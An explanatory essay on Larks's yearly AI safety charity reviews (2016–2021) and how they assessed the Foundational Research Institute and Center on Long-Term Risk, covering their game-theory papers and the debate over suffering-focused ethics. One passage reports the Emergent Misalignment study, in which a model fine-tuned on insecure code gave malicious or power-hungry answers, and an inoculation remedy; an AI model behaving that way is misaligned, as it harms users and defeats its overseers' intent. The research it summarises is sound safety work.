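# Larks's evaluations of the Foundational Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016–2021

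## The yearly reviews and the organisation they assessed

Larks is the pseudonym of a donor who, from 2016 to 2021, published a yearly comparison of organisations working on AI safety (research on how to keep highly capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe). He wrote for prospective donors with limited time to read, and posted the reviews towards the end of each year on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites that many of them already used. Four of the six editions have a section on the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a small group that became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2020. It aims to prevent futures that contain vast amounts of suffering, whereas most of the other groups were more concerned with human extinction.

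Larks knew the AI safety field socially but worked outside it. In 2018 he blamed some omissions on procrastination, a computer game and a new job at a hedge fund. In 2019 he attributed some of his reviewing habits to a background in institutional investment. Years earlier he had been a summer fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that does mathematical work on AI safety, and he had donated to it for a long time.

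### What the reviews were for

When Larks started the reviews, donors could find assessments of single organisations but no comparison between them. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had published a review of MIRI, but Larks complained that it didn't show whether MIRI was a better choice than other organisations. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had explained why he gave to MIRI, but he could hardly have recommended his own employer, so his choice was little evidence that MIRI was better than FHI.

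Larks planned to read what each organisation had published that year and compare it with what the organisation had spent, to get a rough sense of its average cost-effectiveness. He would then look at its reserves to see how urgently it needed money. He likened this to the work of a securities analyst and to what GiveWell does for global health charities. The fifth edition, *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, still used the GiveWell comparison.

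The comparison breaks down at one point, and Larks said so in the first edition. GiveWell can count extra years of life and an analyst can count profits, but nobody can measure how much a paper changes the chance of an AI catastrophe. He fell back on judgement. For each paper he asked which problem it advanced and by how much, and whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. (In 2017 and again in 2018 he remarked that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science".)

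Average cost-effectiveness also differs from what a donor wants to know, which is what the next donation will buy. Open Philanthropy had tried to assess this by asking about papers from MIRI's recent hires, since new money mostly pays for new people. Larks thought this was plausibly a mistake. Investors worry about companies that "buy growth" to hide trouble in the core business, and he thought a research group could do something similar, with each new hire looking productive while the founders produce less. He therefore preferred to judge the whole organisation.

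Larks published his own donation decisions in rot13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places, so that readers could form a view before seeing his.

### The rules behind the verdicts

Larks's most consequential rule was to judge organisations on their papers and mostly disregard their outreach. One reason was that papers are much easier to measure, whereas it is hard to work out who deserves the credit if the world grows more worried about AI. He also believed that progress had to come from persuading AI researchers, and that popular campaigning, unlike good technical work, does not persuade them. He called policy outreach to the general public "probably negative in expectation" because he feared a fight like the one over climate change, with AI researchers on the other side.

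This rule leaves out much of what FRI and CLR did. Larks noted in 2019 that the organisation had previously put more of its effort into movement-building and fundraising, which count for almost nothing under his method. So do the talks at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, FHI and elsewhere that the Center on Long-Term Risk listed in its own account of 2020. Those audiences were largely the specialists Larks wanted people to persuade, so here the rule seems to rest on the first reason (measurement) much more than the second.

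He credited joint papers, roughly speaking, to the first author's organisation, and gave other contributors' organisations a line in a list. This is a reasonable reading of how authorship works in computer science, but it disadvantages a small group whose researchers often write with outsiders. The 2019 FRI section has no reviewed papers, although FRI researchers co-authored work that he reviewed under other headings.

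Larks also considered track record. He accepted that judging by past output disadvantages new organisations, and thought this was right. Start-ups raise money from people who know the founders, and public companies from strangers who read the accounts; he thought charities should work the same way. In the 2019 edition he contrasted this with what he called a "Great Man theory" of giving in the San Francisco Bay Area, where funders look for someone brilliant who understands the problem. He saw some merit in that approach, but worried that it directs money to good talkers and the funders' own friends.

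In practice, though, the "track record" Larks assessed in each edition covered only about twelve months, from December to November so as not to miss the last weeks of the previous year. He would not credit the same result twice, so in 2017 he gave MIRI no credit for a theorem he had praised in 2016. This approach works only if output is fairly steady from year to year. Larks said he hoped it was, but for a team of about ten it probably isn't. He reviewed four pieces led by FRI in 2018, none in 2019 and five led by CLR in 2021. A donor who read only the 2019 edition would have seen no work led by the organisation. CLR published its research agenda on cooperation and conflict between AI systems at the very end of 2019, apparently just too late for that year's edition.

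Larks ranked technical work above strategy. He argued that a theorem adds to earlier theorems, while a new overview tends to replace the old one, and that mainstream AI researchers respect mathematics as a signal of quality. "Mankind cannot live on strategy white papers alone", he wrote in 2016. By 2018 he had a simple model of how the field succeeds, in which people identify interesting problems, which draws in newcomers, and then solve them, which brings prestige and draws in more. The model did not include strategy papers. He made an exception for technical strategy, such as arguments over which of two alignment methods is more promising. He admitted that, as a non-expert, he found the wordy papers much easier to judge, even though he thought the technical ones were worth much more.

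Finally, Larks worked mostly from public documents. He told readers in 2019 that he could offer "exterior scooping". An outsider is less likely to favour friends, and readers can check most of what he relies on. But much of the field's discussion takes place in private documents that Larks never saw. Organisations sent him some figures privately. He trusted researchers to have reported their simulations honestly, and he did not generally check their proofs.

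### From FRI to CLR

Larks gives 2013 as the year of FRI's founding. In June 2016 Olle Häggström, a newly recruited adviser to the institute, quoted its description of itself in *Advisor at the Foundational Research Institute* (2016), which said that FRI brought researchers together to study "how humanity can best reduce suffering in the future". Artificial intelligence was one of eight fields it listed, along with sociology, international relations and animal welfare. That breadth may partly explain why the first two editions of Larks's AI safety review left FRI out.

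FRI was the research arm of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a German and Swiss group that also ran a project encouraging professional poker players to give to charity. Larks reported that by 2018 nearly everything EAF did was FRI, and that a project on the suffering of wild animals only used EAF's legal entity and donation page, though EAF's website that year gave the impression that FRI and the wild-animal project were equal halves of the foundation. FRI and EAF shared their accounts, which matters for donors (see finances).

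The institute was based in Berlin and moved to London in late 2019. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that in 2020 it combined the suffering-risk work of EAF and FRI under the new name, so calling the change a renaming is a slight simplification. The 2018 and 2019 editions list Jonas Vollmer and Stefan Torges as the organisation's leaders, and the 2021 edition lists Torges and Jesse Clifton.

An *s-risk*, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Max Daniel, then FRI's executive director, reserved the term for outcomes with vastly more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. For example, a future civilisation might run trillions of software minds as cheap labour, and those minds might be able to suffer. That would be an s-risk come true, even if humanity had survived and believed it was thriving. Extinction, by contrast, would leave nobody to suffer.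 Larks listed the organisation under "existential risk research" from 2019 onwards, which is a fair description of its general field but blurs this difference.

*Suffering-focused ethics* is the family of moral views behind the organisation's priorities. These views hold that reducing suffering matters more than adding happiness. Suppose a hospital can either treat five patients in constant agony or give a million healthy people a slightly nicer afternoon. If pleasure and pain count equally, the million afternoons could outweigh the agony. A suffering-focused view gives the five patients priority. Such a view need not assume that most lives contain more suffering than happiness. The family is also broader than its best-known member, negative utilitarianism, which holds that reducing suffering is all, or nearly all, that matters. Larks thought the whole family misguided, for reasons covered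 in a separate section.

Astronomical suffering is terrible on almost any moral view, so a person can work on s-risks without accepting suffering-focused ethics. Accepting it adds a reason to put that work first.

### Coverage by year

Larks seems to have added FRI to the reviews partly because one of its researchers suggested it. In a comment on the 2017 edition, Kaj Sotala mentioned two papers he had written for the institute and proposed that Larks include it next time. Larks included it the following year.

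| Edition | Name used | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | None | No section. EAF's poker fundraising project appears in a short paragraph on charities that Larks felt unable to evaluate |
| 2017 | None | No section. Sotala asks for one in the comments |
| 2018 | EAF / FRI | First full section |
| 2019 | FRI | Section, with no papers led by FRI |
| 2020 | CLR | First section under the new name |
| 2021 | CLR | Last section |

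### Disclosures and conflicts of interest

Larks sent draft sections to the organisations before publishing, and FRI received them in both 2018 and 2019. This let it correct factual errors, and the 2018 section includes information from EAF about how EAF was organised. The safeguard was limited because it depended on the organisations finding time to reply. In 2019, the managers of one grantmaking fund had not returned their corrections when the review came out and had to post them as comments.

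Organisations could also opt out. FHI asked Larks to leave it out of the 2017 comparison, and he wrote only brief notes on a few of its papers. In 2018 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative asked him after publication to delete its section, and he "reluctantly" did. FRI's sections stayed up, but these omissions meant that the set of organisations compared was partly self-selected.

Larks was unusually frank about his friendships. In 2018 he listed ten organisations where he had personal friends and several where he did "not really", including EAF/FRI. He advised readers worried about bias to give the second list extra weight, and added that he also knew less about those groups directly. Both points seem right. His coolness towards FRI is unlikely to be personal, but he mostly had to rely on its papers, whereas friends at MIRI or FHI could explain the purpose of a strange-looking project.

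In 2021, however, Larks wrote that he had accumulated many conflicts of interest during the year and that another ethical constraint prevented him from naming them all. He told readers to assume that he might have a conflict with any organisation in the review. This was awkward because in 2016 he had called Open Philanthropy's disclosures about MIRI "painful to read", and he acknowledged having criticised others for laxity. Because the warning applies equally to every organisation, it is nearly useless for judging the CLR section, where a reader cannot tell whether his conflict was large, small or absent.

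### The end of the series

The 2021 edition was the last. The workload may have had something to do with it. Larks had complained in 2017 that his day job left him far less time than the year before, and in 2019 he apologised for cutting corners and asked for volunteers to help with the next one. Meanwhile the field kept growing. In 2021 he described his coverage of one Berkeley centre as only a sample of what its researchers had written, and warned that this made large, prolific groups look less productive than they were. (A small group such as CLR had the opposite advantage, since he could read most of what it put out.)

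The series is well regarded in the field. *Timeline of AI safety* lists its start under 2016, in the same entry as the launch of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. LessWrong's moderators promoted the 2019 edition on their front page, partly for its value as a bibliography. *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review* calls summarising a year's research heroic in itself, and drawing conclusions for donors from it much harder still. This praise is for the breadth of Larks's reading and the willingness to reach conclusions at all, not for any particular verdict. The verdicts on FRI and CLR rest on a few paragraphs a year.

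## How Larks read the research

Larks usually gave a paper one paragraph, with a summary first and his reaction at the end. Over the four editions he wrote twelve such paragraphs on work led by FRI or CLR, and some contain no reaction. Most of the twelve papers concern the risk that AI systems with different goals could do great harm to each other, and to the people they act for, even when some agreement would have been better for everyone.

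### 2018: decision theory, threats and suffering

Caspar Oesterheld's *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2018) starts from an old dispute in philosophy. A reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One holds a thousand pounds, and the other holds a million only if the predictor foresaw that you would take that box alone. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already inside. Evidential decision theorists take only the second box, because people who do so nearly always find the million.

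Oesterheld asked which decision theory describes an AI whose only goal is a high score from an overseer. If the overseer looks only at the state of the world, the AI's own decision theory determines its behaviour. If the overseer instead looks only at the AI's action and calculates its expected value, the overseer's decision theory determines the AI's behaviour.

Larks called this an interesting paper and was surprised that nobody had checked before. His summary correctly says that Oesterheld matches types of AI agent to decision theories, but it omits the overseer. The overseer seems to me the more useful half, since a designer can change what it looks at. Oesterheld, Emery Cooper, Miles Kodama and colleagues later tested language models on such problems in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), and found that more capable models leaned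 towards the evidential answer.

Tobias Baumann's *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* (2018) proposes protecting an AI against extortion by giving it an extra goal that nobody really cares about, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere of a specific diameter. An extortionist would then threaten to make the sphere, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI negotiates for a museum, and an extortionist demands 30, threatening to burn a painting that the museum values at 100. The AI pays four times in five, and when it refuses, the extortionist burns the painting. The museum's expected loss is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44. Now suppose the AI treats the creation of the sphere exactly as it treats the loss of the painting. Burning the painting costs the extortionist 5 and making the sphere costs 4, so he threatens to make the sphere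 instead. The AI still pays four times in five, but the museum now loses nothing when the AI refuses, so its expected loss falls to 24.

Larks saw that the remaining 24 doesn't go away, because the AI may still give in and the surrogate only limits the damage when it doesn't. He was puzzled by a variant in which the surrogate would be unpleasant for the attacker to act on, and in effect asked whether attackers would "just be ignoring" it. His doubt fits the numbers. If the sphere cost 10 to make, the extortionist would expect 24 − 2 = 22 from threatening to make it and 24 − 1 = 23 from threatening the painting, so he would go back to threatening the painting.

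Larks didn't raise the opposite difficulty. A surrogate that is too convenient a target may attract extortionists who would otherwise have made no threats. In the example, the museum ends up worse off if the number of threats rises by more than about 83%.

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argued that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. A superintelligent AI might cause one, for instance by running huge numbers of simulations whose inhabitants suffer, but it might also be the only thing able to prevent one. The paper came out late enough in 2017 to be covered in the 2018 edition. Larks thought they covered the possibilities well but were "overly focused on suffering as a bad outcome". Since the paper is explicitly about suffering, this makes more sense as an objection to the institute's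 values, which he disliked.

Sotala's *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI* (2018) proposed encouraging companies to collaborate on narrow AI, in the hope that they would continue to do so when building general AI. Larks replied that it wasn't clear how anyone would do this. That is a fair objection, and one he usually had to strategy papers.

### An empty year and a missing agenda

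FRI led nothing that Larks reviewed in 2019, but its researchers contributed to a paper he reviewed under Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2019), by William MacAskill, Aron Vallinder, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, argues that someone unsure whether to follow causal or evidential decision theory should usually follow the evidential one. In a large universe with many similar agents, your choice is evidence about what they all do, which makes the stakes much higher if the evidential theory is right.

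In December 2019 Jesse Clifton published *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, the research agenda behind most of CLR's work over the next few years. Clifton asked how AI systems could make credible promises and threats, which bargaining procedures would keep them from fighting, and whether current machine-learning methods produce agents that cooperate. He also covered humans who stay involved in an AI's decisions, and the decision theory underlying these topics.

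None of the four editions reviews it. The 2020 edition could have, since for other groups it did pick up work from the previous December, such as a paper on AI debate dated 15 December 2019. Nor did Larks think agendas didn't count. In 2018 he called an agenda on AI governance by Allan Dafoe, then at FHI, potentially very valuable, and in 2020 he wrote at length and warmly about one by Andrew Critch and David Krueger that also deals with situations involving many AI systems. My guess is that he simply missed Clifton's. (The 2020 section does link to CLR's own summary of its recent research.)

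Leaving out the agenda matters more for CLR than it would for a large group, because Larks reviewed only three of CLR's pieces in 2020. The agenda would have been a fourth, and it explains why two of those three exist.

Counting by year also suits agendas poorly, because an agenda's value depends on what people later do with it, and by the time anyone can tell, the reviewer has moved on to another year's papers. Clifton's agenda has held up rather well. In 2025, Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan, Jesse Clifton and colleagues published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds this kind of research. They sorted the ways groups of AI systems can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and treated commitment problems and private information as causes of failure, as Clifton had in 2019.

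### 2020: malevolent people and mistaken beliefs

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann observed that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's worst catastrophes, and worried about what such people could do with advanced AI. They suggested developing tests of malevolence that are hard to fake and using them to screen candidates for very powerful positions. More speculatively, they discussed selecting against these traits if parents ever start choosing embryos for intelligence.

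Larks liked the detail and said he hadn't seen much on the subject before. This is substantial praise by his standards, since he cared whether anyone else would have done the work. He described the traits as the "dark triad", psychologists' term for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but Althaus and Baumann also included sadism, which is arguably the most important trait for a group worried about suffering.

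Others have since written about the political side. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar pointed out that a would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI systems loyal to one person could remove that check.

CLR has become more interested in whether AI systems could pick up malevolent traits. Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton wrote about preventing this in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023). Niels Warncke of CLR then worked with Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues on *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version in January 2026. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious or power-hungry answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared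 when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

That suggests a remedy, which Daniel Tan, Anders Woodruff, Niels Warncke and colleagues tested in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). During training they added an instruction that asked for the unwanted trait, and afterwards they removed the instruction. The model showed less of the trait than one trained without the instruction, presumably because it had learned to link the trait to the instruction. This is practical work on current models, and it's only distantly related to the problem of an AI that wants to hurt its rival in a negotiation.

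Clifton's *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020) is closer to the agenda. It examines what could go wrong when several developers each release a capable AI to act for them. Several stable arrangements may be possible, and each developer may have built its AI to aim for a different one. The AIs may also start with different beliefs, in which case they can end up in a disaster even if each reasons well from its own beliefs.

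Larks thought the point about different arrangements was well known and the point about beliefs was new. His example was Saxons who wrongly think the Vikings are bluffing. For illustration, suppose the Saxons lose 40 if they pay tribute, 100 if they lose a war, and nothing if they call a bluff.

| | Saxons' belief | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the Vikings are bluffing | 70% | 10% |
| Expected cost of refusing tribute | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 |
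| Cost of paying | 40 | 40 |
| Cheaper choice | Refuse | Pay |

The Saxons refuse, and lose on average 50 more than if they had paid. Their arithmetic is correct, since anyone who puts the chance of a bluff above 60% should refuse. Better reasoning would help them only if it also changed their estimate of that chance. The Vikings may lose too, if they preferred tribute to war.

In *Towards Cooperation in Learning Games* (2020), Clifton and Maxime Riché looked for learning algorithms that developers could safely agree to use. Their "learning tit-for-tat" trains towards an outcome that is good for both sides and punishes a partner that seems to be training towards something else. Detecting this is hard because an agent sees only its partner's behaviour and has to infer how the partner is learning. In two simulated social dilemmas, the algorithm cooperated with copies of itself and resisted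 exploitation by selfish learners. Larks reported that the pair had run some experiments, but didn't give the results or his opinion of them.

### 2021: delegates and bargaining

The 2021 edition covers CLR's most mathematical work, including the only paper that Larks challenged that year. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) generalises the idea behind surrogate goals. Several principals each send a delegate to play a game. Before play starts, the principals can agree to forbid some options and to have the delegates pursue payoffs different from the principals' own.

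Call the original game G and the altered one G′. Write Π(G) for the outcome that the delegates would reach in G, and uᵢ for the real payoff to principal i. Then G′ is a *safe Pareto improvement* on G if

uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every principal i, with certainty.

It is a strict one if at least one principal also has some chance of doing better. The payoffs in this definition are the principals' real ones, whatever the delegates are told to pursue. "With certainty" means that the principals don't need to estimate how likely the delegates are to reach each outcome.

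For example, the Saxon and Viking kings could tell their envoys to rule out war and to treat a tournament exactly as they would have treated one. If the envoys would have made peace, they make the same peace. If they would have gone to war, they hold a tournament, and both kings are better off. Neither king has to know which it would have been. He does have to assume that the envoys will play two games with the same structure in the same way, and Oesterheld and Conitzer make this assumption explicitly. (They also assume that delegates never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does.)

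Larks objected that this seems to demand very competent principals, "at which point do they really need agents?" Oesterheld and Conitzer's set-up mostly answers this. Their principals trust the delegates to play well but can't predict how they will play, and seeing that a tournament is better than a war takes much less skill than negotiating a peace. The scheme also needs delegates because a king can't decide to fear a tournament as much as a war, but a developer may be able to build an AI that does.

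Still, I think Larks had a point. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, under their assumptions, finding safe Pareto improvements is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large game. The principals also have to agree on the change and trust each other to give the new instructions, and if they can do all that, they might be able to agree on a treaty instead.

Later work has partly addressed both problems. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied players who submit programs that can read each other's code. Under fairly mild conditions, each player prefers a program that will renegotiate a bad outcome, so the players don't need to agree on a particular improvement beforehand. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Nathaniel Sauerberg and Oesterheld addressed the problem of trust by asking which improvements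 players can reach using only promises whose breach would be visible afterwards, such as a promise never to use a certain weapon. They found efficient ways to check whether an improvement exists for some kinds of promise, and proved that the problem remains hard for others.

In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (2021), Julian Stastny and colleagues tested AI agents in games with more than one way to cooperate. One agent might try to maximise the total payoff and another to split it evenly. Both are cooperative, but each can seem to the other to be cheating. Existing algorithms that did well in simpler games often failed here. Larks reported this correctly and thought the situation was likely to arise with several advanced AIs. In a revised version, *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), the team let agents switch between ideas of fairness.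 This helped a good deal, but agents that accept others' norms more readily are also easier to exploit.

Two essays by Clifton deal with the Saxons' predicament more directly. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021) explains why watching an opponent may not correct a false belief. Someone who always turns down low offers may hate unfairness, or may be building a reputation that he'll drop when the stakes are high enough. Until then, both behave identically. *Collaborative game specification* (2021) suggests that the two sides compare their views of the situation before bargaining and try to agree on a common one. But each side has a reason to lie. Larks summarised both essays accurately, noting the lack of trust, but gave no opinion of either.

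The last piece was Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). Birds are complicated and people understood them poorly, yet engineers built aeroplanes soon after they had light enough engines. Kokotajlo argued that the brain's complexity is similarly weak evidence that human-level AI is far off. Larks again summarised without comment. The argument has aged well, since AI has advanced a great deal without anyone first working out how the brain works. Kokotajlo left for OpenAI in 2022 and later led the team behind *AI 2027* (2025), a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress.

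### Was the reserve about CLR?

Larks ended his most favourable reviews with "Overall I thought this was an excellent paper." No FRI or CLR paper received this line, but he used it so rarely that its absence gives a donor almost no information. By my count, he gave it to seven of about ninety pieces in 2018 and five of about 110 in 2021. He gave it to none in 2020, and in 2019 FRI had no paper that could have received it. At those rates, a group with four average papers in 2018 and five in 2021 could expect about 0.5 such reviews in total.

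His remarks on similar work elsewhere are more informative. In 2021 he reviewed two overviews of cooperative AI by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) and *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground* (2021). He complained that much of the material was about human coordination, and wanted more on things that only AIs could do, such as rewriting themselves to share a single goal. If anything, this preference should have favoured CLR, because surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements are ideas of that kind.

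He was much harder on Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), which describes competition between AI-run companies gradually destroying humanity. Larks replied that perfect competition is normally wonderful for customers, and that companies under that much pressure couldn't afford to fortify themselves against the public. This is a good objection to Critch, but it doesn't apply to CLR's work. The Saxons and Vikings fight because one side can't tell whether the other is serious, not because they are competing for customers. Economists and political scientists have long accepted that kind of uncertainty as a reason rational parties end up in wars neither wanted.

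Larks doesn't seem to have rated CLR's work lower because it came from CLR. He used a new "GameTheory" tag on six pieces in 2021, four of them CLR's, and called none of the six excellent. He gave the two from other groups competent summaries and very little judgement, as he did most of CLR's. He had admitted that he found technical papers harder to assess than wordy ones. His reviews reflect this, as his longest argument about multi-agent AI that year was over Critch's stories, which contain no mathematics.

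## The objection to the organisation's ethics

Larks objected far more strongly to the organisation's ethics than to any of its papers. In 2018 he wrote that it had been "rather negative utilitarian" in the past, and he called negative utilitarianism "an absurd and potentially dangerous doctrine". In 2019 he called FRI's suffering-focused ethics "quite misguided", though he added that the organisation seemed to have approached the subject thoughtfully. He wrote almost exactly the same in 2020 and 2021.

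The two verdicts are about different things, so the change need not be a softening. Larks could think the whole suffering-focused family of views misguided and its strictest member absurd. He never withdrew the 2018 verdict, which he said he had always held, and from 2019 his objection also covered mild views on which suffering counts for only somewhat more than happiness. His opinion of the people does seem to have softened. The word "dangerous" disappeared from his section on the organisation, and "thoughtfully" appeared.

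FRI may have prompted the new wording, since it saw his drafts in both years and he introduced "suffering-focused" as FRI's own term. The new label is more accurate, but it broadens his objection, and Larks didn't supply the broader argument this requires. In 2018 he had referred readers to an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, but in his later sections on the organisation he neither discussed it nor offered anything in its place.

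### Ord's case against negative utilitarianism

Ord wrote *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) for friends in the effective altruism movement who found the view tempting. He attacks only the unequal weight the view gives to suffering and happiness, and he distinguishes four versions of that weighting. Because he is sympathetic to utilitarianism, he does not dispute that the right act is the one with the best outcome.

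| Version | What happiness can do | Ord's first objection |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Nothing, since only suffering counts | It is indifferent to the loss of a paradise |
| Lexical | Break ties, but never outweigh any suffering | It would give up a paradise to prevent a pinprick |
| Lexical threshold | Outweigh mild suffering, but never enough extreme suffering | It needs a strange jump in value somewhere |
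| Weak | Outweigh any suffering, at a poor exchange rate | It has no clear scale for comparing the two |

Ord objects to absolute negative utilitarianism by imagining a joyful world that is about to lose nearly all its joy, leaving its people with muzak and potatoes. Nobody would suffer, so an absolute negative utilitarian would be indifferent to the loss. A lexical negative utilitarian would prefer the joyful world, but would accept the same loss to spare one person a prick from a rose thorn.

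Magnus Vinding replied in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022) that much of the example's persuasiveness comes from words like "threat" and "loss". If neither world existed yet, and you could create either a blissful one or one whose people are perfectly untroubled and miss nothing, choosing the untroubled world would seem much less callous. This weakens the example, although many people would still create the blissful world and would hardly be indifferent between the two.

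The argument against thresholds starts with a thousand small steps from a pinprick up to agony. If each step makes the pain at most twice as bad, the agony is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as bad as the pinprick, which is enormous but finite. So if some happiness can outweigh a pinprick, and happiness keeps adding up, enough of it can outweigh the agony. Anyone who disagrees has to find a step where the badness jumps, or deny that happiness keeps adding up.

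Simon Knutsson (2016), a Swedish philosopher who defends suffering-focused views, offered two replies. The boundary may be vague, just as no single hair separates the bald from everyone else. Or the value of happiness may have a ceiling. If all possible happiness is worth at most a million units, it can outweigh suffering worth 500,000 but never suffering worth two million. Ord had already listed something like the ceiling among the possible replies and found it unintuitive, but he admitted that he could imagine someone accepting one of them. His argument makes the threshold view harder to accept but does not refute it.

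Ord's main argument applies to all four versions. People often accept some suffering for the sake of greater happiness. Suppose someone accepts 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness, measured by how much each matters to that person's own well-being. The person is 5 units better off. But if suffering counts ten times as much morally, the trade scores 10 − (10 × 5) = −40, and a negative utilitarian ought to prevent it, even if it affects nobody else. With any weight above one, the theory condemns some trades that are good for everyone involved.

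Knutsson answered that everyday examples rarely involve only a trade of suffering for pleasure. Going to the gym is unpleasant, but it also prevents illness later. He offered a purer example, in which a person lets a medical company make them ill for a day and spends the fee on champagne, and he thinks it reasonable to call that trade unwise. He also pointed out that a defender of the view can say suffering is worse *for the person* too, so the trade never benefited them. This makes the view consistent, but it implies that people who would happily repeat the trade are wrong about their own lives. That seems a real drawback, and it is the most serious objection to mild suffering-focused views.

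Other parts of the essay are weaker. Ord claimed that negative utilitarians should want healthcare that saves as few lives as possible, and so should copy North Korea. As Knutsson replied, it is hard to see how worse hospitals would reduce suffering. Ord also knew of no mainstream philosopher who had supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson named several who had supported it or something close to it, including Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who described themselves as members of "the negative utilitarian family".

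Ord agrees with the other side in one passage, which may be the most useful one for a donor. He thought it "perfectly reasonable" to count happiness and suffering equally and still believe that relieving suffering is often the more effective way to do good, a view someone could hold while working at FRI.

### Would it favour ending all life?

When Larks called the doctrine dangerous, he probably had in mind its best-known problem, which R. N. Smart raised in 1958 and Ord repeats. If only suffering counts, the best future is the one with the least suffering, and an empty world has none. Even a violent end would involve less suffering than letting life go on. So a strict negative utilitarian who could end the world ought to do so.

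The objection applies most directly to the absolute and lexical versions. A threshold view has the same implication only if the future would contain enough extreme suffering, and a weak view only if suffering would outweigh happiness even after being given extra weight. As the Center for Reducing Suffering pointed out, the objection need not apply to anyone who combines a special concern for suffering with a rule against killing. Arrhenius and Bykvist used it against the strict version.

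Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replied that ordinary utilitarianism has the same problem. Suppose everyone lives in a paradise worth 100 units of well-being, and someone could painlessly kill them all and replace them with beings whose lives are worth 101. A utilitarian who simply adds up well-being should approve. Knutsson concluded that this objection is no reason to choose ordinary utilitarianism over the negative kind. That is a good answer to Ord, who likes utilitarianism, but it would not reassure a critic who rejects both theories.

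He also doubted that killing everyone would reduce suffering in practice. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering, with nobody left to help them. If all animals died, creatures that suffer could evolve again. The most likely cause of human extinction is advanced AI, which might spread through space and create far more minds that can suffer. He acknowledged, however, that extinction would stop humanity from spreading suffering beyond Earth.

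Utilitarians often defend their theory by saying that people should follow firm rules, such as never killing, because they do more good that way than by calculating. Knutsson replied that killing everyone could still be the right act according to the theory, and that the theory might even favour having a few powerful people prepared to do it. His reply was unusually frank, but it might not reassure a nervous donor.

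### The worry about unilateral action

In his 2018 conclusion, Larks wrote that he was "somewhat more concerned" about "risky unilateral action" at FRI than at other organisations. He named no instance and didn't explain what he meant. The phrase could mean publishing dangerous research, quietly obstructing other people's efforts to prevent extinction or, at the extreme, helping to cause a catastrophe. Elsewhere in the review, he used "unilateral action" for something as mild as publicly criticising bad research when everyone else politely ignores it.

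Any organisation can act alone by mistake. Suppose ten groups could each publish a dangerous finding, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it should. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Unusual values add a different risk. A group that saw no loss in extinction could get all its facts right and still do something that nearly everyone else would want to stop. This is a reason to look more closely at such a group, but it isn't evidence that FRI had done or planned anything of the kind.

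Larks did say that FRI's research on why it is good to cooperate with people who have different values made him "somewhat less worried". Knutsson summarises two arguments for such cooperation, drawing on Brian Tomasik and Caspar Oesterheld, who both wrote for FRI.

In Tomasik's bargaining argument, one group mainly wants to prevent suffering and another wants a large, flourishing civilisation. If they fight over the future, each has an even chance of getting everything it wants or nothing, so each can expect 50% of what it wants on average. A flourishing civilisation with strong safeguards against suffering might give each group 80%. A small group has even more reason to avoid a fight, because it would probably lose, but it also has less to bargain with. If it had only a one-in-twenty chance of winning, the larger group could expect 95% from fighting and would agree only to a deal that gave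 it more.

Oesterheld's argument uses the same evidential reasoning as *The Evidentialist's Wager*, but applies it to distant agents whose values differ from yours. If you override everyone else's wishes when you get the chance, you should expect more of these agents to do the same, often in ways you would hate, and fewer to cooperate. A causal decision theorist would not be persuaded, since your choice has no effect on agents in distant galaxies.

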